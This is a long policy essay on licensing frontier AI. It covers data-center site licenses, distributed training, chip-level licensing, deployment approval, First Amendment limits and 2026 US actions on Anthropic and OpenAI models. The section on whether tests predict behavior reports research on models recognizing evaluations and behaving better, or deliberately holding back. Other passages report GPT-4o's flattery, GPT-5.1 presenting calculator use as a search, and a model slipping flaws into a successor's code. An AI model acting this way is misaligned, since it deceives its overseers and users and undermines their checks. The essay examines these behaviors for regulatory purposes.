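Under British nuclear law, use matters more than ownership. A site license must go to the site's primary user, according to ONR. Many of Britain's old reactors belong to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a public body, but its guidance leaves the main responsibility with the company in day-to-day control. It is unclear who would hold the license at Abilene under this rule, because OpenAI is the main user of the chips, but Oracle has more control over the machines and Crusoe over the building.

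The British license holder can let part of its site to a tenant but cannot hand over its responsibility for safety. Under ONR's *Control of Property Transactions on Licensed Sites* (2022), the lease should define what the tenant may do, control structural alterations, and give the license holder and ONR's inspectors access. The most significant leases need ONR's agreement, and ONR wants 28 days' notice of those of medium significance. If a tenant with duties on the site breaks a license condition, both it and the license holder commit an offense.

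Financial responsibility is also broad. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* requires the license holder to ensure that no occurrence involving nuclear matter on the site injures anyone or damages other people's property. A similar duty for AI would make cloud companies much more careful about their customers. It might also make them refuse small developers, whose fees would not justify the risk.

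For a shared data center, the owner or cloud company seems the better license holder, because it stays when tenants change. It would be responsible for the doors, power, network and its own staff, and would check customers' identities and keep the records of chip time. The tenant would be responsible for its passwords and encryption keys, its own employees, the barriers around its tests, and describing each large job honestly. Both would have to report a suspected theft, since either might discover it first. The 28 days' notice should apply only to tenants large enough to do frontier work, because it would be unreasonable for customers who rent a few chips for an afternoon.

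Protecting a customer's model can leave the cloud company knowing less about how its chips are used. Some chips can keep a model encrypted while they run it, which prevents the company's staff from reading the weights but also from seeing what the customer is doing. The company can certify that a customer used 70 million chip-hours, but if the customer says the job was a weather forecast, the company has to take its word for it.

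A developer that rents a whole building could hold the license itself. Inutec, which treats radioactive waste at Winfrith in Dorset, was once a tenant there and dealt with ONR mostly through its landlord. ONR now lists both Inutec and the company that runs the rest of Winfrith as license holders. The developer would need a lease that gave it real control, including the right to exclude its landlord's staff from the server rooms, and that lasted until it had erased the last copy of the weights. ONR may want a lease of several hundred years for a nuclear power station, where decommissioning can take decades.

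### Training across several sites

The 2023 order counted only machines in a single data center. If a developer put 50,000 chips in each of two buildings 500 miles apart, neither building would reach the threshold.

Distance used to be a serious obstacle because the chips have to combine their results after every training step. For the 500-billion-parameter model, that means sending about a terabyte each way, which takes 80 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If a training step takes five seconds, the chips would be idle about 94% of the time.

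In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published a method called DiLoCo that reduces the waiting. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups exchange and average their changes. In the original experiments, eight groups communicated 500 times less than usual, and the small model they trained was no worse. With an exchange every 500 steps, the chips in the two buildings would train for 2,500 seconds and then wait for 80, about 3% of their time. Google researchers reported in March 2025 that the method still worked well as they made the model larger.

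Independent groups have since trained models over the ordinary internet, though on a much smaller scale. INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect released in November 2024, had 10 billion parameters and used a trillion training tokens, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, described in March 2026, had 72 billion parameters and used about 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took nearly eight times as much computation. That is about 1/200 of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If such projects kept growing at the same rate, they would reach the threshold in 2029, but two models are a weak basis for a forecast.

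Large companies already connect their sites. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model in several data centers in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network that would let new sites in Georgia and Wisconsin run the same training job. These projects are easy to find because the companies own the buildings and advertise the connection. A law can cover them by counting together all the sites used for one job and requiring a license for each.

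A developer that wanted to hide would more likely rent 5,000 chips in each of 20 places. Each site would draw about seven megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data center. A threshold low enough to cover these sites would also cover many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Belfield acknowledges that advances in distributed training would weaken the case for his whole scheme, which relies on data centers being large and visible.

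### Sites abroad and sites that only run models

A national regulator cannot send inspectors into another country without its consent. It can forbid its own developers to train at unlicensed sites anywhere, but foreign developers would still be free to use those sites. The United States also has some influence through its control over chip exports. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, on condition that the companies met security and reporting requirements. These requirements work somewhat like a site license, but once the chips have arrived, the main sanction is to refuse the next shipment.

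Many large clusters spend most of their time running finished models for customers. The 2023 order measured a cluster's capacity for training, but the same chips can often do both jobs, and a company could switch them to training at night. Reinforcement learning further blurs the distinction between training a model and running it, since most of the work is running the model on practice problems.

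Sites that run models also hold weights that a thief might want, and their connections are harder to restrict. Suppose a site sends each of a million users 50 tokens a second, at four bytes a token. That requires 200 megabytes a second, which is enough for a thief to copy out a terabyte of weights in under an hour and a half. The limit of one megabit a second that protects a training cluster would be far too low to run the service. Regulators would need different standards for these sites and would have to inspect many more of them.

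### Chips that need a license

If a developer can spread its chips over 20 buildings, the regulator could try to license the chips instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it has a valid license. The license is a short digital file that permits a set number of operations and carries a signature only the issuer can produce. A protected circuit on the chip checks the signature and counts the operations. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until its owner loads a new license. A counter that cannot run backward prevents the owner from reusing an old one.

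In the running example, an allowance of 10^21 operations per chip would last 29 days and total 10^26 FLOP across 100,000 chips, enough for exactly one run. The total would be the same if the developer scattered the chips over 20 sites or shipped them abroad. But the counter cannot distinguish training from other uses, so a company that runs models for hospitals would also need constant renewals, and a delay at the licensing office could interrupt its service.

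The technology for offline licensing is not ready. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop, treat it as an option for the future if the risks of AI come to justify it. They say it would need strong protection against physical tampering, perhaps even by governments, and against leaks of the chip owner's secrets. In September 2025 James Petrie, a co-author, published a proposed design that puts thousands of independent license checks on each chip, so that an attacker could not defeat it by disabling one circuit. No major manufacturer sells AI chips that work this way.

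Less ambitious mechanisms are closer to use. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss chips that report their location, and chips that encrypt their connections so that only an approved number can work together. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Nvidia firmly opposes anything that can turn a chip off remotely, and its chief security officer argued in August 2025 that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers. Offline licensing does not require a remote switch, but anyone who stole the key that signs the licenses could authorize every chip in the scheme. Offline licensing also would not affect the millions of AI chips already in use, which a determined developer could keep running.

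### A secure building and an unknown model

A nuclear site license lists the reactors and other installations it covers, and the company needs a new license to add a different type of installation. This works because a reactor's design changes little over several decades, so regulators who approve the installation have also examined the source of the danger. In a data center, the same racks may train a weather model in March and a frontier model in June. The site can be physically secure while a developer uses it to train a model that will help any paying customer break into a bank.

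The site's owner can't easily judge that model, but it could check whether someone else has. If the law also required training licenses, the owner could ask for the license number before allocating the chips, much as a pharmacist asks for a prescription. The regulator would assess the developer's plan, and the owner would only have to check that the job on its machines was no larger than the license allowed.

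## Licensing the deployment

A deployment license would apply to the finished model, so officials could examine what it does instead of relying on its developer's forecasts. The usual precedent is the FDA's power to decide whether a company may sell a new drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that this power combines a requirement that the company test the drug with the agency's authority to approve or reject it based on the results. The agency needs the results to make an informed decision, and its power to reject the drug gives companies more reason to test thoroughly.

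### From application to withdrawal

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has finished its 10^26 FLOP model and wants to offer it on a website. Its application would have to describe the whole product, because the same weights behave differently with different filters, tools or system prompts (the standing instructions that come before every conversation). The developer would also state who will use the model and whether anyone outside the company will receive the weights.

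Next, the developer and the regulator agree on requirements. For example, the model might have to be no more useful than a search engine to people with no training in biology who are planning the production of a dangerous virus. Settling these requirements before the final tests prevents officials from raising the standard after seeing the results, and prevents the developer from picking only tests its model passed. The United States delayed some releases in 2026 without a published list of requirements, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, complained that nobody knew what would make those models safe enough.

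The developer then runs the tests, while the regulator's experts repeat a sample of them and try to get around the safeguards. The experts also need a version of the model with the safeguards switched off, to see what a user who defeated the safeguards could do. The regulator can approve the model, refuse it, or approve a narrower deployment, such as access for vetted companies only. It can attach conditions, such as identity checks and a duty to report serious incidents within days.

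After release, officials read the incident reports and repeat some tests through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer cannot give them a better-behaved version. If they find a serious problem, they can order the developer to disable one tool, return to the previous version or shut the model down. Returning to the previous version is often the least disruptive option, because customers still have a model to use.

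### How aircraft and drugs get approved

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the FAA for each new design. The maker may need a calculation, a laboratory test or a flight to show that the design meets each agreed requirement. For example, everyone on a large airliner must be able to get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. In 2006, Airbus got 873 people out of an A380 in 78 seconds. Other requirements concern probabilities, such as the requirement that a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate that rate because they know how often the parts fail.

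The FAA issues the certificate once the maker has met every requirement, without considering whether another airliner is needed. It leaves much of the checking to the maker's own employees.

Nobody can calculate what a new drug will do to the human body, so the evidence comes from giving it to more and more people. After animal tests, the company tells the FDA about its planned human trials and can begin them if the agency does not object within 30 days. Phase I usually looks for toxic effects in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients, often a few hundred and then a few thousand. The FDA then weighs the benefit against the risk, so it may approve a cancer drug that causes hair loss but would not approve a headache pill with the same side effect.

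The FDA can also require studies after approval, but companies have less reason to finish them once the drug is on sale. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later, according to research cited by Carpenter and Ezell. A regulator should therefore get the most important evidence before it grants a license. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong motive to comply because they cannot sell without approval, while large technology companies often treat fines as part of the budget.

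For frontier AI, a regulator could combine the two methods, using a list of requirements for known dangers and a gradual release to find unknown ones. Weighing benefit against risk is harder to copy, because a patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the side effects, while the victim of a cyberattack planned with an AI model may never have used the model.

### Where approval fits frontier AI badly

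Carpenter and Ezell first point to the difficulty of defining the product, which Ball and Ramakrishnan also raised. A drug's molecule stays the same, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients, but a finding about one version of an AI model may not apply to the next. A company that builds a medical chatbot on another developer's model makes choices that affect the chatbot's safety, but it may lack the expertise and access to test it properly. A regulator might have to license both the company and the model's developer.

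Carpenter and Ezell also argue that the possible harms of AI are much less well understood than those of drugs. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to measure it. Experts may be unable to assign a probability to an AI harm they can describe, and they may not have thought of others. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

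Even when testers can recognize a harm, they need a very large number of tests to show that it is rare. If 3,000 test conversations produce no disaster, the testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to about 100,000 disasters a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one a day, the testers would need about 300 million conversations without a disaster.

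The third difficulty is that the harm can spread. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, but a model that helps somebody write a self-copying computer virus can injure people in countries where no one uses the model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that similar rules across countries would matter far more for AI than for drugs. They note that lax countries do not always lead strict ones to loosen their rules. Europe once had weaker drug rules than the United States but moved toward the American standard.

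They think approval regulation could work if regulators could identify the product and the companies that make it, confirm that tests took place, measure the relevant dangers and detect unapproved development. The high cost of frontier models helps because it limits the number of companies and makes their computing power easier to notice. They see enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles.

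Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules, such as incident reporting, could help regulators learn what to test. Drug regulation developed this way. A 1906 law let the federal government remove bad drugs from sale, review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became mandatory in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell admit this approach has a serious flaw for AI, because the worst harm might happen while regulators are still learning.

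Drug regulation also shows that a good indicator needs evidence linking it to the outcome that matters. The FDA often approves a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. An AI model's score on a hacking test would be a similar stand-in for the crime the model might enable. Researchers can at least compare tumor size with survival in later patients, but nobody yet knows how much crime to expect from a model with a given score.

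### Whether tests predict behavior

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days later. A regulator using the same tests would probably have approved the update.

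A more worrying problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mix of test and real conversations. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the researchers' human baseline and 50% for guessing.

There is some evidence that recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, and the model misbehaved moderately more often in some cases. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts helped write, found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. It warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

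More realistic tests can help. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described taking recent user conversations, removing personal details and having a new model write the next reply. Models were much worse at telling these conversations from real use than they were at recognizing ordinary tests. The method could have revealed before release that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. But old conversations cannot show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

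A regulator should therefore treat success and failure in a test differently. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer, it clearly has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have used it badly, or it may have held back. This last possibility is a good reason to release a model gradually even after it has passed every safety test.

### An update every three weeks

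The regulator would struggle to examine all 17 of the developer's yearly updates from scratch, but it would be dangerous to ignore them.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of treating a series of changes as routine. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017 as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967. During development, Boeing gave a new flight control program more power to push the aircraft's nose down, and key FAA officials did not learn of this. In October 2018 and March 2019, the program responded to false sensor readings, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

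The FDA developed a possible answer for medical devices that contain AI. It had approved more than 800 of these devices by May 2024, according to a count cited in *Certified Safe*. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

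The manufacturer of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it for another brand of scanner and promise to release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of strokes. If the retrained program finds 88%, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The manufacturer would need new permission to make the program look for tumors instead, because that changes its intended use.

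A frontier developer's plan could cover bug fixes, changes of tone and cheaper versions of the same model. It should require the developer to compare each update with the version the regulator approved, not just the previous one. Otherwise, if each update were allowed to raise the model's score on a hacking test by two percentage points, 17 updates could raise it by 34 points without any of them exceeding the limit. The plan should also let the developer repair a dangerous fault at once and report it afterward.

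Some important changes to a deployed system leave the model's weights unchanged. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and the company blamed a change to the instructions given to the model that had been active for 16 hours. A change plan limited to retraining would not have covered that change.

Preapproving changes suits frontier AI less well than medical devices. The maker of a stroke detector can specify in advance how well a new version must detect strokes, but developers often update general-purpose models to add new capabilities, and those updates would still need a fresh decision. But if a developer made two major upgrades and 15 minor ones a year, preapproving the minor ones would leave the regulator with two full reviews instead of 17.

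### Use before release

A license for public release would not cover internal use before release, which lasts two months in the example and can last much longer. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it did not plan to release anything with that level of ability for many months.

Internal use can be riskier than public use in some ways. Employees may work with a version that has fewer safeguards and may give it access to the company's code and passwords. A model that writes software for its own successor could introduce a flaw that nobody notices until the successor has millions of users.

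A law could close this gap by defining deployment as any use of a model for real work, inside the company or outside. The developer could still test the model freely on isolated machines, but would need permission before adding code the model wrote to its own systems. The regulator could then widen access in steps, as drug regulators do with new drugs.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What the regulator needs first |
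|---|---|---|
| Closed tests | Testers, on isolated machines | Notice |
| Limited internal use | A few teams, with no access to weights or security systems | First tests for dangerous abilities, and 30 days to object |
| General internal use | All staff, including AI researchers | A log of misbehavior during limited use |
| Limited release | Vetted customers | Tests with and without safeguards |
| Public release | Anyone, through the developer's servers | Incident reports from the limited release |
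| Open weights | Anyone, on any suitable computer | Tests of copies that experts have retrained to do harm |

Developers would object that they find many faults through internal use, and that a 30-day wait would slow the work. This objection has some force, and is a reason to ask only for notice at the first stage. A harder problem is that the regulator cannot easily see what happens inside a company. Carpenter and Ezell note that outsiders can watch drug trials fairly well, because hospitals and independent scientists take part, while AI developers may not document all their internal tests. The rule would therefore depend on access logs, inspections and employees willing to report violations.

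### Weights that nobody can recall

Withdrawing a license has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded. If officials discover a dangerous ability three months after release and withdraw the license, the developer can shut off a model that runs only on its own servers, but people could still be using published weights ten years later.

Publishing a model also weakens the conditions attached to the license. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. The regulator therefore needs to know how dangerous a model could become if hostile users modified it, as well as how it performs in its published form.

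Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous retraining could make the larger one. Its researchers retrained that model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered on its own servers and had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. The test was sensible, but it measured what one team could do with the methods of 2025, and people can keep improving the model for years.

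Developers may be able to make open models harder to misuse. In August 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere described removing text about biological threats from the training data. The resulting models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material. They could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt, so the method worked best against people who lacked that information.

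A regulator could make developers offer a model on their own servers for six months before publishing the weights. This would reveal many faults while officials could still stop the service, but not faults that appear only after someone retrains the model. Open models let researchers inspect AI directly and let hospitals keep patients' data on their own machines, and a long delay would postpone both benefits. The delay would also achieve little if a foreign developer had already published an equally capable model.

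### Permission to publish and the First Amendment

The US First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which stops people from speaking until an official agrees. Requiring a license to publish a model resembles prior restraint. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), published in the free speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the order a prior restraint or a licensing system. An essay on the legal website Lawfare argues that language models are themselves a kind of "pure speech", which the government can restrict only for the strongest reasons.

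The best-known precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who developed an encryption program as a Berkeley student in the 1990s. The government classified such programs as munitions, so he needed a license to publish it online. A federal judge ruled that code was speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court found the restrictions unconstitutional. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) recounts that the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never finished because the government loosened the rules first.

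*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the most detailed reply to the objection. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt dangerous AI development. Mark and Scher argue that Bernstein's case protects programs that people read and discuss, and so probably protects the algorithms that developers write to train a model. The weights, they argue, are a long list of numbers that nobody reads and that instruct a machine. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) draws the same distinction in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Critics answer that a language model's function is to produce expression, so a court cannot neatly separate the two.

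Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people write with a model as an extension of their own speech, and so to protect it. Salib, another legal scholar, thinks AI output is not itself protected speech, but that rules about it deserve some scrutiny, as rules about loudspeakers do. A license would be possible under either view.

Their more useful argument assumes that models do receive protection. They say a licensing scheme can still be constitutional if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. The Supreme Court developed safeguards of this kind in a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland. The government would face a much harder test if it banned publication outright. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War because it could not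 prove that serious harm was certain.

The rule that the government must justify a refusal is hard to reconcile with drug approval, where the company has to prove its case and the FDA can refuse because the evidence is insufficient. Under Mark and Scher's safeguards, inconclusive tests might not justify keeping a model off the market. A law could reduce the conflict by requiring developers to supply the evidence and letting officials refuse an incomplete application. Once the evidence was complete, the agency would still need to identify a specific danger to refuse a license, and to defend that finding in court.

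The legal standard also depends on whether the tests concern the content of speech. If they do, the government needs a compelling interest and a narrow rule, rather than just an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. A test of whether a model copies itself to another computer seems to concern conduct. A test of whether it explains how to make a biological weapon is harder to classify, and Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to prepare for the stricter standard.

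They think such a rule could meet it, and rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison is weaker for open weights than they suggest. The Court stressed that the law covered help coordinated with those groups and did not restrict independent speech, while a developer that publishes weights offers them to everyone.

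### What the courts have said since

The most relevant later ruling concerns files for printing guns. New Jersey restricts their distribution, and the group Defense Distributed claimed that the files were speech. In February 2026, a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit appeals court rejected that claim in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). The court created a five-factor test for deciding when the First Amendment protects code (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, 2026). The group lost because it had not provided enough facts to show that its files were expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026).

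The Third Circuit's ruling helps a government that wants to license weights, because the developer would first have to explain what it expresses through them. But the ruling binds only courts in that circuit. The court refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*), and Defense Distributed then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, the group argues that other appeals courts wait until a later stage of the analysis to consider what code does.

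Courts have also been fairly receptive to narrower AI laws. In March 2026, a federal judge in California found that the state could probably require developers to publish summaries of their training data, because the summaries give customers useful information about a product (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). Another judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*), and that case is now before the Eighth Circuit. Neither law requires permission before release, so the rulings support a license only indirectly.

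Because the Supreme Court has not settled whether model weights are speech, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system. This seems prudent, since firm deadlines and quick appeals would help developers even if the courts later decided that the Constitution did not require them.

A license also needs a clear basis in statute. Mark and Scher argue that no existing agency has the power to license frontier models in general, and that recent Supreme Court decisions make it risky to stretch an old law to cover them. The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on export rules, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether letting someone send questions to a model counts as an export. A customer has challenged that order in court.

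Finally, the government must treat license holders fairly. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and denied it due process when it labeled the company a supply chain risk (*Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026)). The label followed a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models and the company's public statements on AI policy. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* notes that the government could appeal and that a separate case was pending in Washington. If the court's reasoning stands, an agency could not refuse or withdraw a license because a developer had criticized the government.

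*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a retitled version of Mark and Scher's paper, adds that the law must define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. A court may find that a company still waiting for its first approval has little legal interest at stake, but a company whose license the agency wants to revoke can usually expect notice and a hearing. For a dangerous model, the law could let officials suspend the service immediately and hold the hearing within days.

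## How governments already control releases

The United States, China and the European Union can each stop a company from offering an AI model to the public, though none of them calls that power a license. China comes closest to licensing, because its officials expect to review a chatbot before its public release there. The EU lets companies release a model first and can intervene later. In 2026, American officials used an export law to force two Anthropic models off the market after their release, and delayed the release of an OpenAI model with a request.

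### The June order and the export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Some administration officials had publicly compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but the order that President Trump signed on June 2 was much milder. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", which it and the government select together. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed 90 days,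 and some industry officials wanted 14.

Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court (section 5(c)), so a developer that wanted to challenge its treatment under the framework would have to sue under another law.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which it had just released. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

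The Commerce Department's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce has often sent private "is-informed" letters of this kind to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

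It is doubtful that the department had this power. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export, and a bill now before Congress would give it authority over remote access. The power also has a gap for the releases a regulator would most want to control. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* points out that export rules generally do not apply to software its maker has published for anyone to use. If Anthropic had already put the weights online for free download, the same letter would probably have had no legal basis.

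### What Anthropic had to do to get its models back

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not name a test that the models had failed. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had described only one narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in saying so, but the government published no evaluation that outsiders could use to check the claim.

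In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the department. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler also said that no other department had to approve the letter, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licenses. The Commerce Department could therefore impose the license requirement more easily than it could have granted Anthropic a license.

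On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what criteria would restore access, how long the decision would take and who would make it. They also asked whether rival models had the same abilities, since a rule about a dangerous ability should apply to every model that has it.

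On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the export controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic formally no longer needed a license, but it was now offering its models under conditions that an official could enforce by restoring the license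 requirement.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the arrangement should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders.

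CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, so the request delayed it by 13 days.

A White House official rejected the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. The tests and meetings had been voluntary. It seems OpenAI would not have broken any law by going ahead on June 26, although Lutnick could have sent it a letter that evening like the one Anthropic received.

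### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Models under review would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and several officials would take part in each review instead of a single office, according to leaked details in a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from August 4.

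Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, but in September *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it still had not done so.

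There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to do well on them, but this does not justify hiding the procedure. Under the June order, a small developer can ask whether its model is covered, which helps a little. But it cannot work out the answer in advance, and it may not know how long officials will take or which of them will decide.

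The administration has since relied more on the companies' own checks. On September 29, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results. The Accord does not require companies to get an official's consent before any release. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". On December 3, officials met the signatories, who agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 and aim for a first board committee meeting by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

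A new interagency "Super Intelligence Force" is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on October 4, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The deadline is therefore around the beginning of February.

### Whether the American practice is a license

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. It accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but says that together the steps let the administration set the standards for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only, because the company had seen the government force Anthropic's models off the market two weeks before.

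Kessler's testimony is good evidence for this. When asked what would make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's path. Companies are under more pressure to join a voluntary scheme once the official who can impose a license requirement has said this to Congress. OpenAI described its preview as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, but a company that feared a ban would give the same explanation.

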